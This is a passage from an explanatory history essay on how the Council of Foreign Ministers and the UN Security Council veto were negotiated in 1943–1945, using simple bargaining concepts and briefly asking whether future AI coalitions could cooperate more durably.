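# The Council of Foreign Ministers and the Security Council veto: why the postwar machinery for great-power cooperation deadlocked, and whether AI coalitions could do better

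## Two bodies to keep the victors in agreement

The victors of the Second World War planned to keep working together through two bodies, the Council of Foreign Ministers and the United Nations Security Council. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the Big Three, agreed on both between the summer of 1944 and the summer of 1945. The foreign ministers were to write the peace treaties, and the Security Council was to keep the peace afterwards, by force if necessary. By February 1947 the ministers had finished treaties with Italy, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland, the "minor Axis states" that had fought on Germany's side. Germany had no final settlement until 1990, and the Security Council never received the armed force its founders had planned.

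### What the alliance rested on

Britain and the United States, both capitalist democracies, became allies of the Soviet Union, a Communist dictatorship, through circumstance rather than friendship. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 and America's entry into the war that December put them on the same side. On 1 January 1942 they and 23 other governments signed the Declaration by United Nations. Each signatory promised to put its full resources into the war against the Axis powers it was fighting, and to make no separate armistice or peace. *Origin and Evolution*, the opening part of the United Nations' yearbook, contains the declaration's text.

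The second promise mattered a great deal because everyone feared a separate peace. According to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, a university textbook, the Americans and British avoided hard bargaining with Stalin in 1942, when his position was weak, in case it tempted him to settle with Hitler. The Allies also put off discussing their postwar aims. So the German threat kept them together and also gave them a reason to leave their worst disagreements for later.

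Stalin gave a good idea of how much the allies' cooperation had depended on that threat when he and Roosevelt discussed a Soviet attack on Japan at Yalta in February 1945. According to the American minutes in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (1945), he said that the Soviet people understood the war against Germany, which had threatened their country's existence. They would not understand a war against a country with which they had no great trouble, unless certain political conditions were met. The conditions under discussion were the southern half of Sakhalin, the Kurile Islands, a warm-water port and the use of the Manchurian railways. Stalin was bargaining and had every reason to make his public sound hard to persuade, but he had not needed such conditions to fight Germany.

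Meanwhile, the armies were settling many questions without negotiation. *What's the context* (2015), by British government historians, describes Stalin's military position at the time of Yalta as dominant, with a front that stretched from the Baltic to Yugoslavia and troops on the Oder, about 40 miles from Berlin. Germany surrendered in May. When the three leaders met at Potsdam in July, the Soviet Union had still not declared war on Japan, according to *The Potsdam Conference*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The one major enemy that all three had fought was therefore already defeated. Japan surrendered in August. The two defeats removed the danger that had discouraged the allies from quarrelling, along with most of their need for one another's soldiers, but their armies stayed roughly where they were when the fighting ended.

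In the Moscow Declaration of October 1943, the Big Three and China stated that their united action in the war would continue "for the organization and maintenance of peace and security". They also undertook not to use their forces inside other states after the war except for the purposes of the declaration and after "joint consultation". That phrase is weak, because a government can consult its allies, hear their objections and go ahead anyway without breaking its word. The declaration also created no authority to deal with a government that did break its word.

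### One body to write the peace, another to keep it

The Security Council came first. American, British and Soviet officials drafted the plan for it in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, and a second round of talks brought in China. According to the United Nations yearbook, the Security Council was to have eleven members. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and "in due course" France would have permanent seats, and the other six members would serve two-year terms. All members of the organisation would give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and bind themselves to carry out its decisions. Each permanent member would have a veto, the power to block any decision that was not procedural.

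Someone still had to decide where the frontiers ran, what the defeated states would pay and which governments the victors would recognise. President Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, proposed a way to settle these terms at the first sitting at Potsdam on 17 July. According to the Soviet record in RevDem's *The Potsdam Conference* (1945), he cited Versailles, where the victors of the First World War had met in 1919, and argued that an unprepared peace conference would open in a tense atmosphere and take too long to decide anything. He wanted the foreign ministers of the five permanent members to draft the terms beforehand.

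Stalin asked which bodies would be subordinate to which. Churchill answered that the new Council would exist alongside the Security Council, the regular meetings of the three foreign ministers agreed at Yalta, and the European Advisory Commission, which had worked out the surrender terms and occupation zones for Germany. In the end the leaders recommended dissolving the Commission and kept the three-way meetings.

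The smaller allies had a modest place in these arrangements. The next day Churchill questioned a phrase that would send the finished treaties to the United Nations. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, explained that the 1942 Declaration called for it. According to the *Thompson Minutes*, one of the American records of the conference, Stalin said it made no difference, since the three powers would represent the interests of all. Churchill said that was all right if it was clear.

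On paper the division of labour was sensible, since a body that keeps the peace needs a peace settlement to uphold. But the same governments dominated both bodies, so a dispute in one was likely to spread to the other.

### The Potsdam terms

The agreement reached at Potsdam, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Protocol of the Proceedings of the Berlin Conference*, set up a Council of the foreign ministers of Britain, the Soviet Union, China, France and the United States. The ministers would normally meet in London, starting no later than 1 September 1945, and each would have a high-ranking deputy who could carry on the work in his absence. Their "immediate important task" was to draw up treaties with the five minor Axis states and propose settlements for Europe's unsettled territorial questions. They were also to prepare a peace settlement for Germany, which a German government would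 accept once an adequate one existed. They could take up other business only if the member governments agreed to refer it to them.

The protocol contains no voting rule. Since no minister could sign a treaty on another government's behalf, the Council in practice operated under a unanimity rule, meaning that any participant could block a decision by objecting. Membership therefore mattered a great deal, and the ministers spent their first days at Potsdam arguing about it.

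They began with China, and both sides' records of 17 July largely agree on what was said. Stalin had no objection in principle to the American plan, but he asked why China should take part in European affairs. Truman replied that China was one of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Churchill sided with Stalin, saying that China was far away and had not fought in Europe. According to *Cohen Notes*, another American record, he also asked whether Truman really wished to discuss the administration of Germany with a Chinese delegation. Truman gave way almost at once, saying he would not object if the foreign ministers left China out.

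They kept China in, but with a limited role. On 18 July Byrnes proposed five members, with China taking part only in questions that concerned the Far East or the whole world. That way, the machinery for an Asian peace would already exist if the war with Japan ended soon. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted five members for a Council whose business went beyond Europe, but then raised the same sort of objection to France. France had taken no part in the armistices with Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland, and he saw no reason for it to help prepare those treaties. When Anthony Eden, for Britain, complained that the Council would have three members for some purposes, four for others and five for still others, Molotov said that this was due to the actual situation.

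Thompson recorded that Eden then suggested giving membership for each treaty to the countries that had signed the armistice with the state concerned. This seemed to satisfy everybody. A day later Byrnes noticed that the wording would exclude France from the Italian treaty, the only minor treaty in which Molotov was content to include it. France had been at war with Italy but had signed neither of the Italian surrender documents. The final text therefore says that France "shall be regarded as a signatory" for Italy.

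Under the clause, the Big Three and France were to draft the treaty with Italy, and the Big Three alone were to draft those with Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary. Britain and the Soviet Union were to draft the treaty with Finland, because the United States had never been at war with it. China had a seat on the Council but no part in drafting any of the five treaties.

The protocol left unclear whether members invited to discussions could also take part in decisions. When Byrnes reopened the clause on 19 July, he said, according to Thompson's minutes, that if France had not been at war with a country, it would be present at the discussions without necessarily taking part in the decisions. Molotov accepted the motion. But the protocol provides only that other members "will be invited to participate when matters directly concerning them are under discussion", and within two months the ministers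 were quarrelling in London over what that allowed.

### The meetings, 1944–1947

The dates of the ministers' meetings in 1945 and 1946, the peace conference, and the signing come from the Office of the Historian.

- **21 August – 7 October 1944:** Dumbarton Oaks. The Big Three, and then China with the Americans and British, draft the plan for the United Nations.
- **4–11 February 1945:** Yalta. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settle the voting rule for the Security Council.
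- **25 April – 26 June 1945:** San Francisco. Fifty states complete the United Nations Charter.
- **17 July – 2 August 1945:** Potsdam. The Big Three create the Council of Foreign Ministers.
- **11 September – 2 October 1945:** London. First session of the Council.
- **16–26 December 1945:** Moscow. The American, British and Soviet ministers meet without France and China.
- **17 January 1946:** London. First meeting of the Security Council.
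- **25 April – 16 May and 15 June – 12 July 1946:** Paris. Second session of the Council.
- **29 July – 15 October 1946:** Paris. Twenty-one nations discuss the draft treaties.
- **4 November – 12 December 1946:** New York. Third session; the ministers complete the five treaties.
- **10 February 1947:** Signing of the treaties.
- **March–April 1947:** Moscow. The Council turns to Germany and Austria.
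- **November–December 1947:** London. The Council tries again.

### A disputed field

Four terms from the study of bargaining help explain why some of these meetings produced treaties and others produced nothing. A small example can introduce them.

Two neighbours both claim a ten-acre field. He ploughs six acres and she ploughs four, and each acre yields one sack of grain a year. The valley has no court or police.

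The *default outcome* is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Here both keep ploughing the land they hold, so he gets six sacks and she gets four. He can manage on six sacks for a long time, so he has no reason to hurry or to accept any boundary that leaves him with less.

An *outside option* is what a party can obtain by acting alone or through another body. Suppose she could fence off her four acres and work them with a third farmer down the road for five sacks. She would then turn down an offer of four and a half, even though it beats the default outcome. The fence would also make it harder to join the field together later.

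A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party keeps because it does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even with no higher authority to enforce it. Suppose two neighbours share a field, with the well on his part and the only gate to the road on hers. Every week he lets her draw water and she lets his cart through. Each favour brings a benefit of 3 to the neighbour who receives it and a loss of 1 to the one who grants it, so both come out 2 ahead. A neighbour who takes the favour without returning it gains 3 that week and nothing afterwards, because the other stops cooperating for good. Let *p* be the chance each week that they will still need each other the next. Keeping the bargain is then worth 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + …, or 2/(1 − *p*), which is more than 3 whenever *p* is above one third. If she digs her own well, *p* drops towards zero and the arrangement fails, even though both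 neighbours are as honest as before.

The wartime alliance looks much like the well and the gate. Each of the Big Three could be fairly sure of needing the others the following month while Germany was undefeated, but much less sure after May 1945.

A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain that would benefit everyone fails because a party cannot be trusted to keep it later. If one person drained and ploughed the whole field, it would yield fifteen sacks instead of ten. He offers her six sacks to move off her part, which would leave him with nine. Both would gain, and six is better even than her deal with the third farmer. But once she moved, he would hold all ten acres and could keep all fifteen sacks. She can see this, so she stays.

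In the summer of 1945, Soviet troops were in Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, British and American troops were in Italy, and four armies each occupied a zone of Germany. Without a treaty, those armies could stay. When Truman asked at Potsdam what "Germany" should mean, Stalin answered that Germany was what it had become after the war, and that it was "impossible to get away from the results of the war". He accepted the Germany of 1937 as a starting point for discussion, but this did not change what territory his troops held.

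The diplomats of 1945 had two councils and many signed declarations to hold their alliance together once its enemy was gone. Every member already occupied part of the territory, and no higher authority could enforce their promises. An AI coalition, meaning several AI systems with different goals that cooperate for a shared purpose, could one day face the same problem if the opponent that had brought them together disappeared. Could it hold together better than the wartime alliance did?

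## How the veto was written, 1944–1945

The Security Council replaced the Council of the League of Nations, where far more states had a veto. The victors of the First World War had founded the League in 1919 with a unanimity rule, under which a decision of its Council or Assembly normally needed the agreement of every member at the meeting. Except on procedure and a few matters where an interested state had to stand aside, any member could block a decision, even one about its own conduct. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, puts the number of vetoes at up to 15 in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly.

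When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and China asked the League of Nations to act, Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League. The League did better with disputes between smaller states, such as one between Finland and Sweden.

President Wilson's negotiators had included the League veto partly to reassure the US Senate, but it failed to do so. Under Article X of the League's Covenant, members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against aggression, and that promise held whether or not the Council voted. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge warned that the promise would take away Congress's power to declare war, and the United States never joined the League.

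The planners of the new organisation drew partly conflicting lessons from this. They wanted fewer vetoes, but the Americans also remembered the Senate's fight over the League. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945), Senator Tom Connally said that the biggest difficulty in that fight had been that a nation could be committed without its approval. The League had also expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and James writes that Stalin cited the expulsion to justify his demand for a broad veto.

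### Washington's first plan

On 29 December 1943, Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, sent Roosevelt an outline of the new organisation in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would sit indefinitely on an "Executive Council", probably with some elected members. The council would decide procedural questions by a simple majority and most others by a two-thirds vote.

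Hull's drafters could not choose between two voting rules for the most serious decisions, such as imposing terms on the parties to a dispute or using force against an aggressor. One rule required unanimity among the four powers. The other required a three-fourths vote, which would let three of them overrule the fourth. The drafters listed three possibilities for what the fourth power would have to do after such a vote. It might have to carry out the decision like everyone else, it might be free to stay out if it had voted against but not if it had abstained, or it might be free to stay out in either case. Under the last two options, it would still have to promise not to obstruct the others.

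Their hesitation is understandable. If the Soviet Union or the United States had been outvoted, nobody could have made it take part or keep a promise not to obstruct.

Under either rule, the Executive Council would not count the vote of a state directly involved in the dispute. Roosevelt gave the draft his general approval in February 1944 and initialled it "OK FDR".

Hull told the President that the whole plan assumed that the four powers would consider themselves morally bound not to go to war with one another or with anyone else, and that each would keep adequate forces and be willing to use them against aggression. If both assumptions held, a veto would do little harm, since powers that agreed would rarely need it. The plan had no remedy if they did not hold.

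### Voting in one's own dispute

The Soviet delegation at Dumbarton Oaks objected to the clause on voting by parties to a dispute. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt*, written on 21 September 1944, describes the disagreement. The Soviets wanted permanent members to have a veto on everything except procedure, including on whether the Security Council could consider a dispute. The British wanted no party to a dispute to vote on it, and the Americans had taken much the same position.

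Roosevelt had already raised the issue with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, whom he received in his bedroom at the White House on 8 September. *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)* records the President's argument that American husbands and wives in trouble could always state their case but never vote on it. Roosevelt also warned that the Soviet proposal would run into difficulty in the Senate. He later asked for the comparison with marriage to be included in the telegram to Stalin.

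In *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, Stalin (1944) insisted that the four powers be unanimous "on all questions", including those that directly concerned one of them. He added that the Soviet Union could not ignore "certain absurd prejudices" that often kept others from viewing it objectively.

Stalin was right that the Soviet Union would be outvoted, and Churchill thought so too. When Churchill and Roosevelt met at Quebec that month, they considered leaving the voting question to a later meeting of all the United Nations. According to the record in *Québec Conference 1944 (OCTAGON)*, Churchill feared that the Russians would refuse because they knew they would be "overwhelmingly defeated" there. As James points out, Britain and the United States could safely give up their votes in their own disputes because they expected to have plenty of friends on the Security Council, while the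 Soviet Union expected none.

Officials at Dumbarton Oaks had sketched a compromise by 13 September. Parties to a dispute would lose their votes in the Security Council on peaceful settlement, which meant investigating the dispute, urging the parties to negotiate and recommending terms. They would keep their votes, and any veto, on enforcement. Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department official in charge of drafting, later explained to the Chinese that peaceful settlement resembled the work of a court, where nobody judges his own case, while the use of force was a political question. According to the U.S. State Department's *Informal Minutes of Meeting No. 2 of the Joint Steering Committee*, the British official Gladwyn Jebb remarked that this distinction "had not found favor in any high quarter". The governments published their proposals in October with a note that they were still considering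 the voting procedure.

### The Yalta formula

Within two months, a compromise that no senior figure liked had become American policy. An October draft circulated by Hiss, in *The Special Assistant to the Director of the Office of Special Political Affairs*, recommended it because a party to a dispute could not prevent the Security Council from considering the dispute, and the United States could prevent "any use of its armed forces without its specific consent". The Americans had also heard that the British now agreed with the Soviets. If neither government would change its position, the drafters were ready to accept a complete veto "reluctantly", provided that it was temporary. They suggested limiting it to a fixed number of years or reviewing it at the end of such a period.

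Roosevelt proposed the compromise to Stalin in a message dated 5 December, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces with Stalin's reply. Roosevelt accepted that, "as a practical matter", decisions about threats to peace and the use of force needed the agreement of every permanent member. In return, he asked the permanent members to abstain from Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes. He argued that this would raise their moral prestige without endangering their vital interests.

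Stalin rejected Roosevelt's draft in the last week of December. He wrote that any attempt to bar a permanent member from voting "at any stage" could be disastrous, because some great powers might be played off against others. In theory, he added, most of the permanent members could be excluded from the same decision. His examples were votes on threats to peace and on action against them, but Roosevelt's draft let every permanent member take part in those votes.

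Gromyko made the case better two weeks later, in a long and friendly talk recorded in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)*. He said the Security Council would first have to decide whether a dispute might come to threaten the peace. Roosevelt's draft treated this decision as part of peaceful settlement, so a power involved in the dispute could not vote on it. Gromyko argued that if the great powers split at that point, they would damage the unity on which everything else depended.

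Pasvolsky replied that a veto could not hide a disagreement among the great powers, because the veto itself would reveal it to the world. The important thing, he said, was for them to settle their differences before anything came to a vote. Gromyko then suggested, without authority from Moscow, that the Security Council might discuss any matter freely, even one involving a great power, so long as every decision still needed unanimity.

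At Yalta, Stalin was still resisting on 4 February 1945. James writes that Churchill was inclined to give way and that Anthony Eden disagreed with him in front of the Americans. Two days later Stettinius, by then Secretary of State, presented the formula again, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff record shows. Molotov accepted it on 7 February. The Soviets also obtained British and American support for separate United Nations membership for Ukraine and Byelorussia.

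### Three votes under Article 27

The Yalta formula went into the Charter almost unchanged. *Article 27* gave each of the Security Council's eleven members one vote and required any seven votes for procedural decisions. All other decisions needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A party to a dispute had to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and under a related paragraph on settling local disputes through regional bodies.

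Suppose that a small country outside the Security Council complains that Britain has seized its fishing boats.

The members first vote on whether to put the complaint on the agenda. Britain, the Soviet Union and two elected members vote against, and the other seven vote in favour. This is a procedural matter, so seven votes are enough and the complaint goes on the agenda.

The Council next votes on a proposal to investigate the seizures under Chapter VI. Britain has to abstain because it is a party to the dispute. Eight members vote in favour and two elected members vote against. The proposal passes because the eight include the other four permanent members. If France had been one of the two opponents, the proposal would have failed with the same count of eight to two. A permanent member therefore can't veto a Chapter VI proposal about its own dispute, but an ally with a permanent seat still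 can.

The investigators find that Britain was in the wrong, and the Security Council votes on cutting off trade with it. Cutting off trade is enforcement, so Britain may vote. It votes against, the other ten members vote in favour, and the proposal fails.

The elected members could also block a decision, but only if at least five of the six withheld their support, whereas a permanent member could do so alone. A decision needed seven votes, so the five permanent members needed at least two elected members to vote with them.

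### A veto on talking

When the San Francisco conference opened in April 1945, the smaller states could not tell from the formula's text how it would work. On 22 May they sent the great powers 23 questions about it. In question 19, they asked who would decide, in a doubtful case, whether a matter was procedural.

The questions exposed a disagreement that the Yalta agreement had concealed. In early June the Soviet government announced that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. The Americans were alarmed, though they had heard the claim at Dumbarton Oaks nine months before.

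On 4 June 1945, Stettinius and Pasvolsky argued with Gromyko over whether a permanent member should be able to stop the Security Council from discussing a situation (Hartley, 1945, *Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation*). Gromyko said that discussion was the first link in a "chain of events" that might end in war, and sometimes the most important link. He said a permanent member would block discussion only in rare cases, when the discussion would harm the organisation. Pasvolsky asked how a government could refuse to discuss a situation before it knew what the situation was.

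Stettinius then read out Roosevelt's explanation of the formula at Yalta, which included the right to full and free discussion. Gromyko replied that this was only an interpretation of what the leaders had decided. He had a point, because the agreed text did not mention discussion, but the Americans had certainly meant to protect it. A memorandum for Roosevelt dated 2 February, reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*, warned that the smaller powers would be disillusioned if a great power could veto discussion. When Stettinius complained that the two sides were divided over "such a little thing", Gromyko asked why, in that case, the Americans did not accept the Soviet version. Stettinius later gave the example of a dispute between Mexico and Honduras over fishing rights. A Soviet delegate answered that the Security Council would obviously have to vote before discussing it.

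Truman had meanwhile sent Harry Hopkins, formerly one of Roosevelt's closest aides, to Moscow to talk mainly about Poland. Hopkins raised the veto with Stalin on 6 June. According to James, Stalin turned to Molotov and asked what the issue was, as if he had never heard of it. After Molotov explained, Stalin called it an insignificant matter and said they should accept the American position. The next day in San Francisco, Gromyko agreed to free discussion.

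Stettinius later wrote that if Stalin had backed Molotov, the conference would not have produced a United Nations. James suggests that Stalin may have felt able to compromise because he was getting his way in Poland, which is possible but a guess. Stalin also conceded little, since a discussion commits nobody to anything and the Soviet Union could still veto an investigation of any dispute to which it was not a party.

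### The double veto

The four governments that had sponsored the conference, the Big Three and China, could now answer the smaller states. In a joint statement, they promised that no single member could prevent the Security Council from considering and discussing a dispute. For steps beyond discussion, they adopted Gromyko's argument that an investigation or a recommendation might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They concluded that the unanimity rule had to apply from the investigation onwards, except that parties to a dispute would abstain.

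The American delegates had already argued over a draft of this on 26 May. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, asked why the veto had to cover investigations, and Pasvolsky answered that the other sponsors and France insisted on it. Vandenberg said that the chain might begin but did not always have to finish. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, said he could agree to something he did not believe in, but would not say he believed in it.

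As Vandenberg saw, each later step towards force would face its own veto, so a permanent member that allowed an investigation could still stop everything that followed. The sponsors' argument works only if a late veto does a government more political damage than an early one. It probably does, because a government that blocks an inquiry looks evasive, but one that shields a state already found guilty looks much worse.

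In their answer to Question 19, the sponsors said there would rarely be doubt about whether a matter was procedural, because the Charter identified its procedural articles. If doubt did arise, the decision on whether the matter was procedural would be open to a veto.

This was the origin of the *double veto*, in which a permanent member uses one veto to have a question classed as substantive and a second to defeat it. In the fishing boats example, suppose nine members want to set up a small committee to collect facts. They consider this procedural, but France disagrees. When the Security Council votes on whether the matter is procedural, France vetoes that. The proposal then counts as substantive, and France vetoes it too. Any permanent member could therefore decide, in a doubtful case, whether its own veto applied.

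James remarks that he might have advised the smaller states not to ask a question without knowing the answer. It was also unclear whom the answer bound. Representative Sol Bloom, another American delegate, thought it could bind only the four governments that gave it. Members of the Security Council later argued about whether it bound any others.

### Evatt's case

Herbert Vere Evatt, who spoke for Australia, was the veto's most persistent critic. Other opponents relied on the principle that all states are equal, which the great powers had endorsed in their wartime declarations. But the Security Council was supposed to command armed forces, with the permanent members' chiefs of staff advising it. Those opponents had little answer to the practical objection that the chiefs of staff could not run a campaign if the United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides.

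Evatt accepted a great-power veto over the use of force, because the great powers would do the fighting. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. He wanted the Security Council to be able to discuss disputes and help settle them peacefully without the consent of every great power. In June, Stalin restored only the right of discussion. Evatt also proposed ways to weaken the veto generally, such as requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion, or passing a blocked matter to a regional organisation.

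Besides the chain-of-events argument, the sponsors had three replies. First, the permanent members would bear the main responsibility for keeping the peace, so they needed a corresponding say. Second, the right was not new, since permanent members of the League's Council also had a veto, and under the new rule no elected member would have one. Third, they said the realistic alternative was worse. Pasvolsky told his colleagues that if the conference rejected the Yalta formula, the only practical option was to give everyone a veto, as in the League, which would "stymie the Organization". Vandenberg answered that there were other possibilities.

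These replies are strongest on the use of force, where Evatt had already conceded the veto. A state that supplies troops has a good claim to a veto over their use, but investigations don't require troops. Some of the Americans privately agreed with Evatt. Nelson Rockefeller, who handled relations with Latin America, thought the unanimity rule could not be justified for peaceful settlement, and said the great powers would win more respect by being honest about it.

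Bargaining power settled the matter, because the Big Three had an outside option and the small states had none of any value. Connally told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his copy and threw it on the table. On another occasion he said that the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia.

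The small states had also lost France as a possible leader of the opposition. The French government had at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, but it changed its mind, partly out of fear for its colonies. A French diplomat cabled Paris that the veto might sometimes be a grave annoyance but could also keep the Security Council from meddling in French affairs.

The committee approved the voting rule in June by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Colombia and Cuba voted against. A proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count. If all fifteen abstainers had voted against the rule, the result would have been 30 to 17, two votes short of the required two thirds. The abstainers may have believed Connally about what would happen if the veto failed.

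### Who wanted it?

The documents do not support the common account that Stalin forced the veto on reluctant partners, a version of which CNN published in 2022 after Russia vetoed action over its invasion of Ukraine. Hull's planners had written great-power unanimity into their outline, alongside a three-fourths rule, before they negotiated with anyone over voting. In October 1944, Pasvolsky told the Chinese that "no differences at all" had arisen over the principle, except in disputes involving a permanent member, and Jebb agreed. An American general said in San Francisco that the military authorities had recommended the formula before Dumbarton Oaks.

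Roosevelt had his own reasons for wanting a veto. In January 1945, while he was still asking Stalin to give up part of it, he told his officials that he worried about what would happen if the Security Council took up a US dispute with Mexico without an American vote. Truman later wrote that all his experts, civil and military, favoured the veto, and that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without it.

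James also rejects the opposite claim, made by some writers, that the veto was an American invention. He speaks of "multiple parentage", which seems right. The governments disagreed over how far the veto should reach. The Soviet Union asked for a broader veto than the Americans wanted, but got less than it asked for. At Yalta, Stalin gave up the veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes involving the Soviet Union, and in June he gave up the veto over discussion.

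James perhaps makes the Americans sound keener on the veto than they were. He quotes Vandenberg as "thrilled" that it was so conservative from a nationalist point of view. Yet on 26 May Vandenberg told his colleagues that he would accept the Yalta formula only because he was forced to. His questions that afternoon suggest that he wanted a veto over the use of American troops but disliked one over investigations, which would reconcile the two remarks.

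The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. Henry Cabot Lodge Jr. said that his grandfather, who had led the attack on the League, would have approved of this treaty.

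## The foreign ministers in 1945: breakdown in London, repair in Moscow

The Council of Foreign Ministers opened its first session at Lancaster House in London on 11 September 1945. Byrnes and Molotov met with Georges Bidault of France, Wang Shih-chieh of China and Ernest Bevin, who had replaced Eden after Labour won the British general election in July. They were supposed to draft the treaties with the minor Axis states. The session ended three weeks later without any signed agreement, and in December three of the five ministers met in Moscow to start again.

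Historians know a lot about the Soviet side of these talks because Stalin and Molotov spent much of the autumn apart and had to put into telegrams what they would normally have said in the Kremlin. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) contains long extracts from this correspondence, which Pechatnov found in Stalin's archive.

### Five ministers in one room

The trouble began when Bevin proposed at the first meeting that all five ministers should discuss everything, but that only the signatories of a country's surrender terms should decide on its treaty. Bevin (1945) later told the House of Commons that he had thought it would be awkward to send ministers out of the room whenever the agenda reached a treaty that did not concern them. Byrnes and Molotov agreed to the proposal. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Secretariat to the Council of Foreign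 Ministers* (1945) records that all five could "attend all meetings and take part in all discussions", while non-signatories had no vote on a peace settlement. On Romania, for example, Bidault and Wang could speak, but only Byrnes, Bevin and Molotov could decide.

This went further than the wording of the Potsdam clause, but it was close to what Byrnes had described and Molotov had accepted on 19 July.

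The arrangement worked for ten days, during which the Council held sixteen full meetings. The ministers agreed that Italy would give Zara and the Dalmatian islands to Yugoslavia, and they accepted limits on Italian armaments. They also heard the Yugoslav, Italian, Australian, New Zealand and South African governments on the future of Trieste. Wang, the Chinese foreign minister, was chairing when the Council decided to hear them, so the invitations went out in his name, and Molotov did not object.

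Bevin told Parliament that the foreign ministers had also practically agreed on the treaty with Finland, which somewhat overstated their progress. According to the State Department's *Record of the Thirteenth Meeting of the Council of Foreign Ministers* (1945), he and Molotov were still arguing on 20 September about whether to limit the Finnish army. Molotov thought it absurd to suppose that Finland could threaten the peace of Europe. Bevin replied that he would accept the other terms only if the army was limited.

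Molotov was in good spirits all the same. In *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR*, Molotov (1945) told Stalin on 19 September that disagreements and feeling out the other side took up the first half or three quarters of any such conference. He was holding back on Italy until he knew what the others wanted from the treaties with Germany's other former allies. He wrote that the four other delegations had tried to act as if they could settle things themselves, but that they could decide nothing without the Soviet Union. He expected hard bargaining and then compromises.

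### Romania, Tripolitania and Japan

The first serious quarrel was about who governed Romania and Bulgaria. Soviet troops occupied both countries, whose governments were friendly to Moscow. On 19 September the American delegation circulated a paper on the Romanian treaty and stated in an attached note that the United States would discuss a draft but would not conclude a treaty until Romania had a broadly representative government.

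Two days later Byrnes and Molotov argued about the note in front of the whole Council, as the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of the Fifteenth Meeting* (1945) record. Molotov asked how the United States could keep up relations with Franco's Spain and Argentina but find Romania too undemocratic. He suggested that the Americans disliked the Romanian government because it was friendly to the Soviet Union. Byrnes answered that the United States had recognised Finland, whose government was also friendly, and was ready to recognise Hungary if it promised free elections. He added that Andrei Vyshinsky, Molotov's deputy, had given the King of Romania two and a half hours to install the present government. Molotov called this hearsay and predicted that the two hours would soon become two minutes.

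Both men had a point. Finland and Hungary were good evidence that the Americans would accept a pro-Soviet government if it came to power in a way they could defend at home. But Washington plainly did not require every government it had diplomatic relations with to be democratic.

Stalin could wait, because without an agreement his army would stay in Romania and Bulgaria, and so would the governments it protected. On 12 September he told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania and, if the others would not move, to threaten to withhold a treaty from Italy. The next day, two days into the session, he considered what would happen if the Western powers then made peace with Italy by themselves. "So what? Then we have a precedent," he wrote, meaning that the Soviet Union could sign separate treaties with its own neighbours. He added that the Soviet side should not be afraid if the session ended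 without major decisions.

The Soviet government also made a new request, to administer Tripolitania, the western part of Libya and a former Italian colony, as a trustee. In June, when the Americans still wanted Soviet help against Japan, Stettinius had written a letter accepting in principle that the Soviet Union could be a trustee somewhere, and Molotov relied on it. Stalin told him to promise that there would be no naval base, but to insist that a few Soviet warships be allowed to use the ports. In the same telegram, Stalin agreed to let a Soviet football team and an opera and ballet company visit Britain.

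Byrnes read Stettinius's letter aloud and said it committed nobody to Tripolitania. He argued that if he called Britain eligible to be a trustee and then refused it the moon and the sun, nobody could accuse him of breaking his word. Bevin remarked that British ambitions had never reached so high. Molotov said he would like more sunshine, and Byrnes replied that Molotov was responsible for most of the gloom at their meetings. Molotov offered to split the blame equally. The ministers left the question of the colonies to their deputies. In old age, Molotov admitted that the Soviet case had been hard to argue.

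Stalin's third demand was for an Allied control council in Japan with a substantial Soviet role. General Douglas MacArthur was running the occupation for the Americans more or less alone, and Byrnes, with Bevin's support, refused even to put the subject on the agenda. Stalin (1945), in *Telegram from the Chairman Council of the People's Commissars, I.V. Stalin*, called the refusal "the pinnacle of arrogance" from people who considered themselves allies. He had also heard that the Americans had seized one or two billion dollars' worth of Japanese gold and had let the British take part, and he told Molotov to hint at this. When Molotov did, Bevin said that gold did not interest him and that the Americans had plenty, and Molotov replied that the more gold people have, the more they like it.

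The Americans wanted a say in Romania, which Soviet troops occupied, but refused the Soviets a say in Japan, which American troops occupied. Stalin wanted almost exactly the reverse. An exchange was therefore possible in principle, and Molotov was soon trying to arrange one.

### A treaty to keep Germany disarmed

On 20 September Byrnes called on Molotov with an offer unrelated to the agenda. Byrnes's assistant, Charles Bohlen, took notes. According to his *Memorandum of Conversation* (Bohlen, 1945), Byrnes recalled Stalin's remark at Yalta that the United States might go home after this war, as it had after the last one, and leave Germany free to attack again. Byrnes asked whether the Soviet government would like a treaty committing the four main powers to keep Germany disarmed for twenty or twenty-five years. If so, he would recommend it to Truman, and both of them would recommend it to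 Congress.

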